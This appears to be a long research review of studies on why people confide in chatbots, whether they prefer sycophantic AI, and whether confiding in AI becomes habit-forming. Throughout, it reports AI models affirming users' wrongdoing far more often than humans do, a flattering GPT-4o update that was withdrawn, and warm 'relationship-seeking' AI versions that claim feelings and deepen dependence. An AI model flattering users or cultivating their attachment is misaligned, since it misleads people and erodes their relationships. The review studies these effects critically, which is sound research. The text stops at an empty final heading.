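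In *Tell me, what are you most afraid of?* (Stock, Schlögl and Groth, 2023), 178 people answered questions from a chatbot shown with a picture of a woman, a picture of a robot, or no picture. Those who saw the woman gave longer and more revealing answers about their greatest fear, but the picture made no clear difference to how revealing people were on the three other open questions. People who saw the woman also reported offering their seat to strangers more often than people who saw no picture did. Stock and colleagues count this as disclosure, but people could equally have been exaggerating to make a good impression.

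Embarrassing subjects don't always make chatbots more attractive. In *LLMs for health*, Beets, Jansen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,388 Dutch adults to imagine using a chatbot for health conditions that varied in how sensitive they were to discuss. People were very slightly less inclined to use one for the more sensitive conditions (2.75 against 2.83 out of 5), and no more or less willing to share personal information. But the researchers didn't ask whether people would rather tell a human. In the sample scenarios, the person had already seen a doctor or psychologist, so the most awkward conversation was over. A sensitive condition could make people more cautious with a chatbot but even more cautious with a person.

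### Stranger, friend or therapist

In Shi and colleagues' three studies, the human was always a stranger, without the shared history that might make a friend worth confiding in. People answer very differently when "human" can mean anyone. At the start of the same paper's 28-day study, 82% of participants chose a human for talking about personal issues and 25% chose a chatbot (some chose both).

That doesn't explain the disagreement with Wenger and colleagues, whose human writers were strangers too. Timing and recruitment probably don't explain it either, since Shi and colleagues ran their first study in March 2025, Wenger and colleagues registered their last one that June, and both recruited through the survey platform Prolific.

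A more likely explanation is that the stranger had a different role in each paper. Shi and colleagues' participants expected a conversation with someone who could react to their story, while Wenger and colleagues' participants expected a single message that they didn't have to answer. In three of the four studies the situation was also imaginary, so they had done nothing that anyone could judge. Shi and colleagues suggest that a conversation makes people think more about being judged. Wenger and colleagues also offered an explicitly empathetic or compassionate message, and people expect more emotional support from humans. When the offer is only to talk, other concerns, such as being judged, can matter more.

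A friend's sympathy means more than a stranger's because the friend knows the person and will still be around next week, but a friend's bad opinion matters more for the same reasons. This may be why people want reassurance from someone close much more than from a chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues found, yet still take some matters to the chatbot. Someone might tell their closest friend about a death in the family but tell a chatbot about cancelling plans for the evening, because only the cancellation makes them look bad.

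Some people hold back even with therapists, who are trained to listen without judgment and must normally keep what they hear private. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people who used AI systems for companionship, and one said they didn't filter themselves with the AI as they might with a therapist. Unlike a friend, a therapist assesses the client professionally, which could make some clients more guarded. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to friends or therapists.

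### At two in the morning

The person who compared the AI with a therapist also said they could talk to it for hours, whereas therapy was an hour every other week. Several others in Eom and Renner's interviews gave reasons that had little to do with judgment. One described waking in the night, unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, with no friend or therapist to call. Another told the AI about worries that came back at two in the morning and felt too repetitive to share with friends. A third mentioned things they couldn't talk about in real life without burdening the people around them.

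Eom and Renner's interviewees also mentioned fear of judgment. One, who is autistic, said that people judged them for oversharing and that they felt safer telling some things to an AI. Another said they didn't "have to be on guard with it". The interviewees came from Reddit forums about AI companions, so the interviews show why committed users confide in AI but not how common each reason is in the wider population.

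Cost, availability, privacy and fear of imposing can't explain why most of Shi and colleagues' participants chose the AI over a human listener. Both were free and available at the same time, and the researchers described the conversation as anonymous and confidential. The human listener was taking part in a paid study, so participants had little cause to feel they were imposing. The experiments are therefore a fairly clean test of how people weigh judgment against support, but a poor guide to how much judgment matters at home, where a friend may be asleep and a therapist may be too expensive.

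Fear of being a burden is easy to mistake for fear of judgment. Someone can be sure that a friend won't think less of them and still not want to wake her. But if they worry that she will be tired of hearing about the same quarrel again, they are partly afraid of what she will think.

Chat logs could help separate these reasons. If people confide in chatbots because they fear judgment, they would take shameful problems to a chatbot at any hour and innocent ones to their friends. If they lack someone to talk to, they would bring the chatbot both kinds of problem, mostly when their friends are unavailable. If the main obstacle is the cost of therapy, they would use a chatbot less for these problems once they could afford a therapist. Weisband and Kiesler found larger effects for sensitive questions, which fits the fear of judgment, but their respondents couldn't choose whether to answer a computer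 or a person.

### Does non-judgment mean agreement?

The person who cancelled on a friend might tell a chatbot everything, including the two earlier cancellations, because they aren't embarrassed in front of it. They may do so even if the chatbot then tells them the friend deserves an apology.

Fear of other people's judgment and the wish for agreement can both send a person to a chatbot. People who want agreement are likely to tell a more selective story than people who come because they don't fear the chatbot's judgment, since they have a reason to leave out facts that count against them, such as plans they cancelled earlier. A developer could look for this difference by checking how often users volunteer such facts.

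The evidence that people choose machines out of fear of judgment concerns what they think the listener's opinion of them will be. Gratch and colleagues asked whether people were afraid that the interviewer would notice their shortcomings. Shi and colleagues asked whether people expected a non-judgmental setting, worried about the impression they would make, and felt able to be themselves and be open about their emotions. None of these questions was about whether the listener would tell them they were right.

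The "heard and validated" question on Shi and colleagues' emotional-support scale was the closest they came to asking about agreement. People didn't rate the AI above the stranger on that scale, as they probably would have if they had chosen it mainly for validation. However, the scale's average could hide a different result on that one question.

The ratings people gave after talking are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues told both the AI and the human listeners that they could "acknowledge and validate" the speaker's feelings. Most participants had therefore probably just talked to a listener who was both non-judgmental and validating, and they may not have distinguished the two qualities. Eom and Renner treat validation and freedom from judgment as separate themes, but they note that one often led to the other. People who felt heard disclosed more, which led to validation.

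It remains unclear whether people still feel safe with a chatbot that tells them they were wrong. If they do, developers could make chatbots more candid without losing the users who came because they feared being judged. But some users may take "you owe your friend an apology" as proof that the chatbot thinks badly of them, and they would feel unjudged only if it agreed with them.

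## Do people prefer AI systems that agree with them?

In experiments, people clearly prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that disagrees. For example, one chatbot might tell the person who cancelled on a friend that cancelling was fine, while the other says the friend deserves an apology. But when researchers made a chatbot more agreeable than the ones people normally use, users liked it no better, and in the largest experiment they liked it slightly less.

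### How agreeable are ordinary chatbots?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI models already agree with people. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice that humans had already answered to test 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3. Another AI model judged whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the person asking had done or planned to do. Among replies that took a clear side, humans affirmed the person 39% of the time.

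The paper's best-known result is that AI models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans, a gap measured in percentage points. Cheng and colleagues label each model with its distance from the human figure of 39%, and The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 points. The average gap on advice questions was 48 points, so the models affirmed people in about 87% of the replies that took a side, more than twice as often as humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* misread the result as 49 percent more likely, which would put the models at about 58%.

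The 49 seems to be an average of that gap and two other figures. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", the models affirmed 51% of posters whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. They also affirmed 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The Reddit figure must be in percentage points, because the posts were chosen so that the human rate was zero.

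These rates leave out replies that neither affirmed nor criticised the person. The median model gave a clear verdict on only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions. A reply without a verdict can still imply approval, for instance if it helps someone word an excuse without addressing whether they need one.

### Agreement compared with disapproval

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined being in a quarrel adapted from a Reddit post. Other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot set up either to affirm or to disapprove.

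After these live chats, people who had been affirmed rated themselves 1.04 points (25%) more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points (10%) less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, reaching 62% for conviction and 28% for willingness to make amends. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed.

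Participants also preferred the chatbot that took their side. After the live chats, they rated the quality of its replies 0.46 points higher and their willingness to return to it with similar questions 0.61 points (13%) higher. They trusted its competence and integrity more, too. But these figures imply that people who received disapproving replies over eight rounds still rated their willingness to return at about 4.7 out of 7, so on average they were more inclined to go back than not.

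A warmer tone did little to reduce the preference for agreement. In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, half of the agreeing replies and half of the disagreeing ones were warm and humanlike, and the rest were neutral and machinelike. Tone made no significant difference to quality ratings or willingness to return. The exception was trust in the adviser's integrity, where the advantage of agreement (0.61 points) almost disappeared when both replies were warm, though that result was only just statistically significant. In the other experiment, half the participants were told that a human had written the reply. They rated it more highly than those who thought it came from an AI, but agreement swayed both groups equally.

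None of the three experiments included a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues say people often took neutral replies as approval. They also report that the affirming chatbot in the live chats endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do. That experiment therefore compared something close to an ordinary chatbot with one that disapproved. It shows that people dislike being told they were wrong, but not that they want more agreement than they already get.

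Without a neutral group, it's also unclear whether affirmation made people surer of themselves or disapproval made them less sure. Ibrahim and colleagues have some evidence that disapproval accounted for much of the difference. In their experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to a neutral one. But blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results could be true.

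Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference in three experiments, with 3,285 people, that compared sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots on politics. PsyPost reports that participants tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of the choice of facts. Validation was the main reason people enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots, while one-sided facts were the main reason their views became more extreme and certain.

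This suggests that a chatbot could keep much of what users enjoy without misleading them. It could tell the person who cancelled that it is understandable to want to stay home after an exhausting day, and still explain how cancelling with an hour's notice looks to the friend.

People also like agreement when the chatbot isn't adapting its opinions to theirs. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people talk to AI assistants instructed to take on particular opinions and personality traits. Participants consistently preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy.

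### Agreement compared with neutrality

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 American adults to describe a situation they wanted advice on and discuss it with three unlabelled chatbots, for three turns each. One chatbot affirmed their views, one offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one questioned their reasoning. All three ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to.

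The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6% of people. The published test statistic implies that the other two received 125 and 102 of the 500 choices (25% and 20%), but not which received more. If people choosing between the sycophantic chatbot and only one of the others split in the same proportions, about 70% would pick the sycophantic one. That is close to the two-thirds who chose supportive reading material in the older experiments that Hart and colleagues pooled.

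People who picked the sycophantic chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Compared with people who picked the challenging chatbot, they also found their chatbot easier to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot more often said that its advice was the most objective.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove any remaining validation, which made it more reserved than the chatbots people normally use. Some participants may have preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it felt more familiar. They also had little time to tire of it in three turns.

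### More agreement than usual

To test whether people want more agreement than they already get, researchers have to include a baseline, the AI system as normally supplied. Braden Hall and William Hart did this in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"), reports that 438 people each discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions.

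People found the validating chatbot more appealing than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The baseline model had about the same effect as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and depth of thought. Lee gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so people may still have modestly preferred either the baseline or the validating chatbot.

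In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They instructed the objective version to put accuracy first, disagree respectfully where appropriate, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. They instructed one version to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no such instructions. On a test with two possible answers, where 50% agreement would be neutral, the objective version agreed with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time, the baseline 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic version.

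Two hundred people then discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. They rated the objective version lowest. Out of 5, it scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. It scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the baseline, and 3.73 for trust, compared with the baseline's 4.26. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

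With only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point. They would probably have noticed a benefit from extra sycophancy if it had been as large as the penalty for objectivity, which was 0.5 to 0.8 points relative to the baseline. They also can't tell whether that penalty came from the chatbot's tone or from how often it agreed, because their instructions changed both. In a separate study with 198 people who wanted feedback on emails, the objective version prompted longer revisions than the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were no better.

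In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,500 American adults in March 2026. They used 30 decision problems from economics and related fields, including how to invest money, how to forecast a company's earnings and how much to give to a stranger. Each participant faced ten problems, said which way they were leaning on each, and then decided either without help or after a chat of about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Some chats used instructions designed to mimic an ordinary consumer chatbot, and others added an instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

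The ordinary version was already sycophantic, with an average of 62% of the considerations it raised favouring what the participant was leaning towards. The extra instructions increased this to 77%. Participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from an average of 65%. These differences are tiny, and the one for reuse could be chance. There was no sign that participants preferred the extra agreement, although 10,000 conversations were enough to detect even a small preference.

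The ordinary chatbot also didn't strengthen people's existing leanings. Across all 30 problems, such as how much of their money to give a stranger, people with opposite leanings who decided alone ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Chatting with the ordinary version narrowed this gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, with both sides moving about equally towards each other. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was almost the same as without a chat.

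Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people apart. People probably moved closer together because the chatbot also told them things they hadn't considered. After an ordinary chat, participants made smaller errors on problems with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect some flattery and allow for it.

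| Research | People | Subject | Agreement compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 | Imagined and real quarrels | Disapproval | People preferred agreement |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | Politics | Disagreement | People preferred agreement |
| Eder and colleagues | 1,000 | Assistants with assigned opinions | Different opinions | People preferred shared opinions |
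| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 | 500 | Personal advice | Neutrality and challenge | 54.6% chose agreement |
| Hall and Hart | 438 | Relationship problems | Challenge and baseline | Preferred to challenge, similar to baseline |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Public policy | Objectivity and baseline | Preferred to objectivity, similar to baseline |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | 30 decision problems | Baseline | Extra agreement slightly less popular |

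Much of this evidence concerns old models. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, ran all of Ibrahim and colleagues' chatbots and half of Conlon and Schwardmann's. Cheng and colleagues published an early version of their paper in October 2025, so most of the models they tested are at least a year old. The evidence for a limit relies more on newer models such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Age may not matter much for this question, since Conlon and Schwardmann also checked 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy since 2024.

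### Why extra agreement earns so little

The results fit together if people dislike being challenged but already get about as much agreement as they want. That would explain why they rate a disapproving chatbot lower, while instructing a chatbot to flatter them barely changes their ratings. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best.

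The theory of pleasant beliefs predicts a limit of this kind, because it implies that people can be happiest with a mildly flattering answer. Many of them may already get such an answer from the baseline model.

Extra agreement may also be less convincing. When a chatbot agreed with Sun and Wang's participants, they found it less authentic if it also complimented them. If regular users adjust for the usual amount of flattery, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, more flattery makes a chatbot less informative.

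In Naveed and Fain's experiment, the baseline version may already have agreed with users so often that the sycophantic versions could add little. On a set of tests about personal and social situations, the baseline validated the user in 78% of its replies and both sycophantic versions did so in 94%, so participants may hardly have noticed the difference. This explains Conlon and Schwardmann's result less well, because their participants noticed enough of a difference to rate the more sycophantic version as less useful.

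The average could also stay flat because users have opposite tastes. If half the users liked a more agreeable chatbot half a point more and the other half liked it half a point less, the average wouldn't change. Ibrahim and colleagues' results make this plausible, since nearly half of their participants turned down the sycophantic chatbot after trying it. Conlon and Schwardmann could look for this split in their data, because each participant had at least three conversations with each version. If the same people kept asking to stay with the more sycophantic version, there would be real demand for it despite the flat average.

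The limit also depends on how agreeable current models are. If users are used to that level of agreement, they might approve less of a noticeably more candid chatbot, even if none of them wanted more flattery. Anthropic halved the sycophancy of its relationship guidance between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it could check whether users rated the newer model's relationship advice lower than they would have without the change.

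### Quarrels, politics and money

The limit on people's preference for agreement doesn't seem to be specific to economic choices. Someone who asks how to invest $100 has little pride at stake and could lose money on bad advice, so they might want something different from someone who has just had a quarrel. But extra agreement also didn't increase people's preference for an AI in Naveed and Fain's policy discussions or Hall and Hart's conversations about relationships. The evidence is most precise for economic choices and least precise for relationships.

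The dislike of being challenged is harder to generalise. It appears in quarrels, politics and policy, but Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test a chatbot that was less agreeable than the baseline. People might welcome a less agreeable chatbot when a mistake would be expensive, just as they pay an inspector to find faults in a house they love. Participants were keener to talk to the AI about complex problems and problems with a correct answer than about moral ones, which suggests they mainly wanted help getting the answer right.

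The moral problems in Conlon and Schwardmann's study were also milder than a quarrel. A participant might decide how much of $3 to give away, but nobody had to face an annoyed friend afterwards. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy might confirm people's views more strongly on subjects closer to their identity. To find out, researchers could ask people about a real conflict and assign them to no chat, a baseline chatbot, a more agreeable one or one that disapproves. Comparing the baseline group with the group that had no chat would show how an ordinary chatbot changes how sure people are.

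### Ratings and choices

People don't always choose what they rate highly. Wenger and colleagues' participants rated an AI's messages as more empathetic than a human's but chose the human more often, and Kwang and Swann found that people favored praise more when they rated feedback than when they chose it. In the experiments on sycophancy, ratings and choices mostly match. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated affirmation more highly than disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose affirmation over the alternatives. Naveed and Fain's participants didn't rate extra agreement more highly, and Conlon and Schwardmann's didn't choose it more often.

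Few of these choices had consequences for the people making them. Ibrahim and colleagues asked people which chatbot they would want to continue with, but didn't make them continue. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that a randomly selected 1% of them would have their choice carried out, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. Their results suggest that extra sycophancy likely reduces reuse by between zero and about 3 percentage points.

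The choice of model made more difference. Participants didn't know which model they were using, but they were 5 or 6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after talking to GPT-5.2 than to GPT-4o. They also found GPT-5.2 more useful by 0.18 points, nearly three times the effect of the extra sycophancy. People seem to care more about having a better chatbot than about small differences in how much it agrees with them.

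The conversations were all short, and participants had little chance to find out whether the advice was good. Someone who doesn't apologize to a friend because a chatbot said they were right may think less of the chatbot when the friend stops replying, or they may blame the friend.

### What people say they want

Naveed and Fain report that when Coelho and Hale surveyed people in several countries about what they expect from AI, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. Yet people rated the version that put accuracy first as the least satisfying. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they don't conclude that anyone knowingly preferred a wrong answer.

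Someone can want the truth and still choose the chatbot that agrees with them, because they think it is the truthful one. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants often called them "objective", "fair" or "honest". If you already think you were right, a chatbot that says so will seem accurate, and one that disagrees will seem to have missed something.

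But some people seem to choose agreement for other reasons. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment felt understood, but they didn't think its advice was especially useful. They might still have said in a survey that they want AI to be truthful, since a general question about AI wouldn't remind them of how they feel after a quarrel.

Telling participants which chatbot was instructed to agree with them would help separate these groups. People who had mistaken its agreement for accuracy should switch to another chatbot, while those who wanted to feel understood might stay. If many people switched, that would suggest that their stated wishes for truthfulness are a better guide to what they want than the choices they made without labels.

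In a registered experiment, *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, researchers planned to ask each participant 40 multiple-choice questions, either on English usage and mathematics or on political and social misperceptions. On 30 of them, participants would see an AI's response and rate it out of five stars, with an incentive to rate honestly. The researchers also planned to vary when participants learned the correct answers. If people who already know they were wrong still give more stars to a response that agreed with them, they must value the agreement for itself. Jaquiery and Yeung's results suggest that many people would stop preferring agreement once they knew the correct answers, although personal questions seldom have correct answers to look up.

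### Complaints about flattery and the campaign for GPT-4o

ChatGPT users have protested against too much flattery, and also against the loss of a model known for it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it noticeably more sycophantic. Users shared examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, as Lee recounts. This fits the idea that users want only so much agreement, because GPT-4o was already agreeable before the update. But complaints are a biased sample of opinion, since people who enjoyed the extra praise had no reason to protest.

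In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users objected, some under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the model's popularity among those who had access, because free users could no longer select it.

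The campaign doesn't prove that people want sycophancy, because its supporters had several reasons to miss GPT-4o. OpenAI said subscribers had told it that they preferred the model's warmth and conversational style, and that they needed more time to move creative work to another model. Some had also confided in GPT-4o for months and felt that they were losing a companion. A chatbot can be warm and still disagree with people, and they can miss it simply because they are used to it.

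Conlon and Schwardmann's participants preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o when they didn't know which was which. This suggests that GPT-4o's appeal to its supporters came partly from their history with it, though a three-minute chat about savings can't reproduce the attachment of someone who has used a model every night for a year. A few very attached users can also be vocal and still have almost no effect on an average rating.

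OpenAI could have tested whether these users missed GPT-4o's agreement by offering them a version with the same tone that was as willing to disagree as its successor. If they had accepted it, the campaign would have been mostly about warmth, but if they had rejected it once it disagreed with them, they probably wanted the agreement too.

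## Does confiding in AI increase the wish for it?

Some of the people who campaigned for GPT-4o may have missed it mainly because they had grown used to it. If confiding in a chatbot makes people want to do it again, part of today's demand comes from past use, so strong demand doesn't show that chatbots serve their users well.

### How a habit builds up

Economists call a good habit-forming if using it now makes a person want more of it later. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) presents the standard model of this process. In the model, an addiction is strong only if past consumption has a big effect on present consumption.

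Confiding in a chatbot could increase the wish to do it again in two ways. Past use could make the next conversation more valuable, for instance because the user has learned what to type. It could also make confiding in a friend less valuable. Someone who hasn't confided in a friend for weeks has more to explain, and may notice that the friend is slower than the chatbot to take their side.

Suppose someone has ten private matters a month and would take two of them to a chatbot if habit played no part. Each matter they take to it adds half a matter to the next month's total. They take 2 in the first month, 3 in the second and 3.5 in the third, and level off at 4, twice the number without the habit. In general, use levels off at x / (1 − k), where x is monthly use without the habit and k is how much each use adds to the next month's total. If k were 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would end up taking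 all ten matters to the chatbot. Becker and Murphy show that when the effect is very strong, some levels of use become unstable, so a small increase can grow into a large one and a small decrease can lead to quitting altogether.

People can also return to a chatbot because they have learned that it is better than they thought. In the laboratory studies by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to an AI for five minutes rated its emotional support 1.07 points higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After the conversation, those who had wanted a human rated the AI as highly as those who had chosen it had rated it beforehand. Such learning should stop once people know what the chatbot is like, and it should last if they take a break from using it, whereas a habit should fade.

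### A month of daily conversations

Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly gave some people personal topics and others non-personal ones, and let the rest talk about whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human.

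The share who picked a chatbot rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who picked a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The change depended on what people talked about, as the table shows.

| Conversations | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
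| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

A month of daily use did not increase people's wish to confide in AI when they discussed impersonal subjects. The open-ended group, which came closest to ordinary use, became clearly more willing to confide in a chatbot, but the fall in its preference for humans could be due to chance. Even in the personal group, fewer than half chose a chatbot at the end, and nearly three-quarters still chose a human.

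The study probably overstates the change somewhat. Before the first conversation, preference for AI was already 11 percentage points higher in the personal group than in the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, random assignment would very rarely produce a gap that large. Dropouts could explain it, since 2,539 people enrolled but the analysis covers only the 981 who completed enough of the daily tasks, conversations and surveys. People who disliked telling a chatbot about their problems had more reason to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the remaining participants' initial preferences, but this can't correct for the loss of people who came to dislike the chatbot and quit.

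The answers are also self-reports about what people would choose, so the study doesn't show whom they actually turned to. Shi and colleagues describe choices as path-dependent, meaning past experience shapes later choices, and warn that this may progressively steer people away from human connection. The study surveyed participants once at the start and once at the end, so it can show a shift but not whether the shift was still growing.

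### Did validation cause the shift?

Shi and colleagues used AI classifiers to measure 13 behaviours in the conversations, such as how often the chatbot validated the user's feelings. The odds that a person chose AI at the end were 1.98 times as high for each additional standard deviation of validation. At that rate, one more standard deviation would correspond to a 48% chance of choosing AI instead of 32%.

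This is a correlation, because the study didn't randomize how much validation each person got. A chatbot validates feelings mainly when the user has expressed some. A person who is warming to the chatbot will tell it more about their troubles and get more validation, so warmth and validation would rise together even if validation had no effect. How often users shared problems (odds ratio 1.91) and how often they sought support (1.85) predicted their final choice almost as well. Shi and colleagues tested each behaviour separately, so they can't distinguish the effect of the chatbot's replies from that of the user's openness. They adjusted for initial preferences and assigned topics, but not for how people's attitudes changed during the month.

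*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults, has the same limitation. Participants who were dependent on chatbots differed from the others in how much they said a chatbot's validation affected their use. Validation may have made some of them dependent, or dependent people may notice it more.

### When agreement is assigned at random

Ibrahim and colleagues first found that people want emotional and esteem support much more from someone close than from a chatbot. They then randomly assigned 391 people to discuss a situation of their own with either a sycophantic chatbot or a neutral one. Participants rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for both kinds of support (d = 0.73 for esteem, 0.54 for emotional) and for certainty (0.39), but not for information.

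In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two chatbots, and then imagined discussing the same matter with that person. Users of the sycophantic chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26). Both results suggest that talking to a friend becomes less appealing after talking to an agreeable chatbot, though participants only imagined the conversation with the friend.

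The fourth study lasted three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user might be making a mistake, so that agreement could do harm.

Participants in the sycophantic group favoured close friends and family over the chatbot as sources of advice less strongly than the neutral group did, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). People also felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, especially if it was sycophantic, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations.

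The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-life social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The two groups reported spending about the same amount of time with other people.

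The sycophantic chatbot may not have lowered social satisfaction, because conversations with the neutral one might have raised it instead. The group without a chatbot would be the natural comparison, but it completed only the first and last surveys, while Ibrahim and colleagues collected social satisfaction as one of their repeated measures. All of these measures are also self-reported, and nobody asked the participants' friends.

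Participants with the sycophantic chatbot felt about as well understood by other people as the neutral group did. But they rated other people only 0.13 points higher than the chatbot for understanding them, compared with 0.56 points in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this smaller gap accounts for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. That estimate is less certain than the difference itself, because they assigned chatbots at random but couldn't assign how understood people felt. Still, it suggests that people can find their friends less satisfying even when they feel no less understood by them.

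The shift towards AI as an adviser appeared early and then persisted. A strong habit would have made the shift grow each week, so k is probably small, at least over three weeks.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of social chatbots over time, also found little evidence that confiding in a chatbot leads people to use it more. Users who disclosed more about themselves at first did not go on to use it more intensively (a coefficient of −0.02) or for longer. There was stronger evidence that heavy use leads people to confide, since those who used a chatbot more intensively at first disclosed more later (0.28). They were also more likely to keep using it. The study was observational, so some other difference between users could explain the pattern.

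### Wanting more while liking less

The best evidence that confiding in AI can become a habit comes from a trial that varied the AI's warmth rather than its agreement with users. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted Meta's Llama 3.1 model to be more or less "relationship-seeking". Replies from the warmer versions included jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user, while replies from the reserved versions were formal and distant.

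After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and come to like the reserved ones more. Yet people with a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew during the month. At the end, their wish for future AI companionship was also 5.8 points higher.

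In a parallel trial, people who had only one conversation showed no such difference a month later. That counts against the idea that the difference arose simply because people found out what a friendly AI was like.

Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less and less. In Becker and Murphy's model, too, past use can make a good both less enjoyable and harder to go without. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The published odds ratio implies a share of roughly 25% with relationship-seeking versions and 21% with reserved ones, so most of these participants would probably have changed in the same way with a reserved version. The rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and may have been partly an ordinary reaction to losing it.

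More warmth didn't always create more attachment. Moderately relationship-seeking versions were the most engaging and produced the strongest wish for future companionship, while the most extreme version put people off. Flattery had a similar limit, since making an already agreeable chatbot more agreeable brought no benefit.

### Are users better off?

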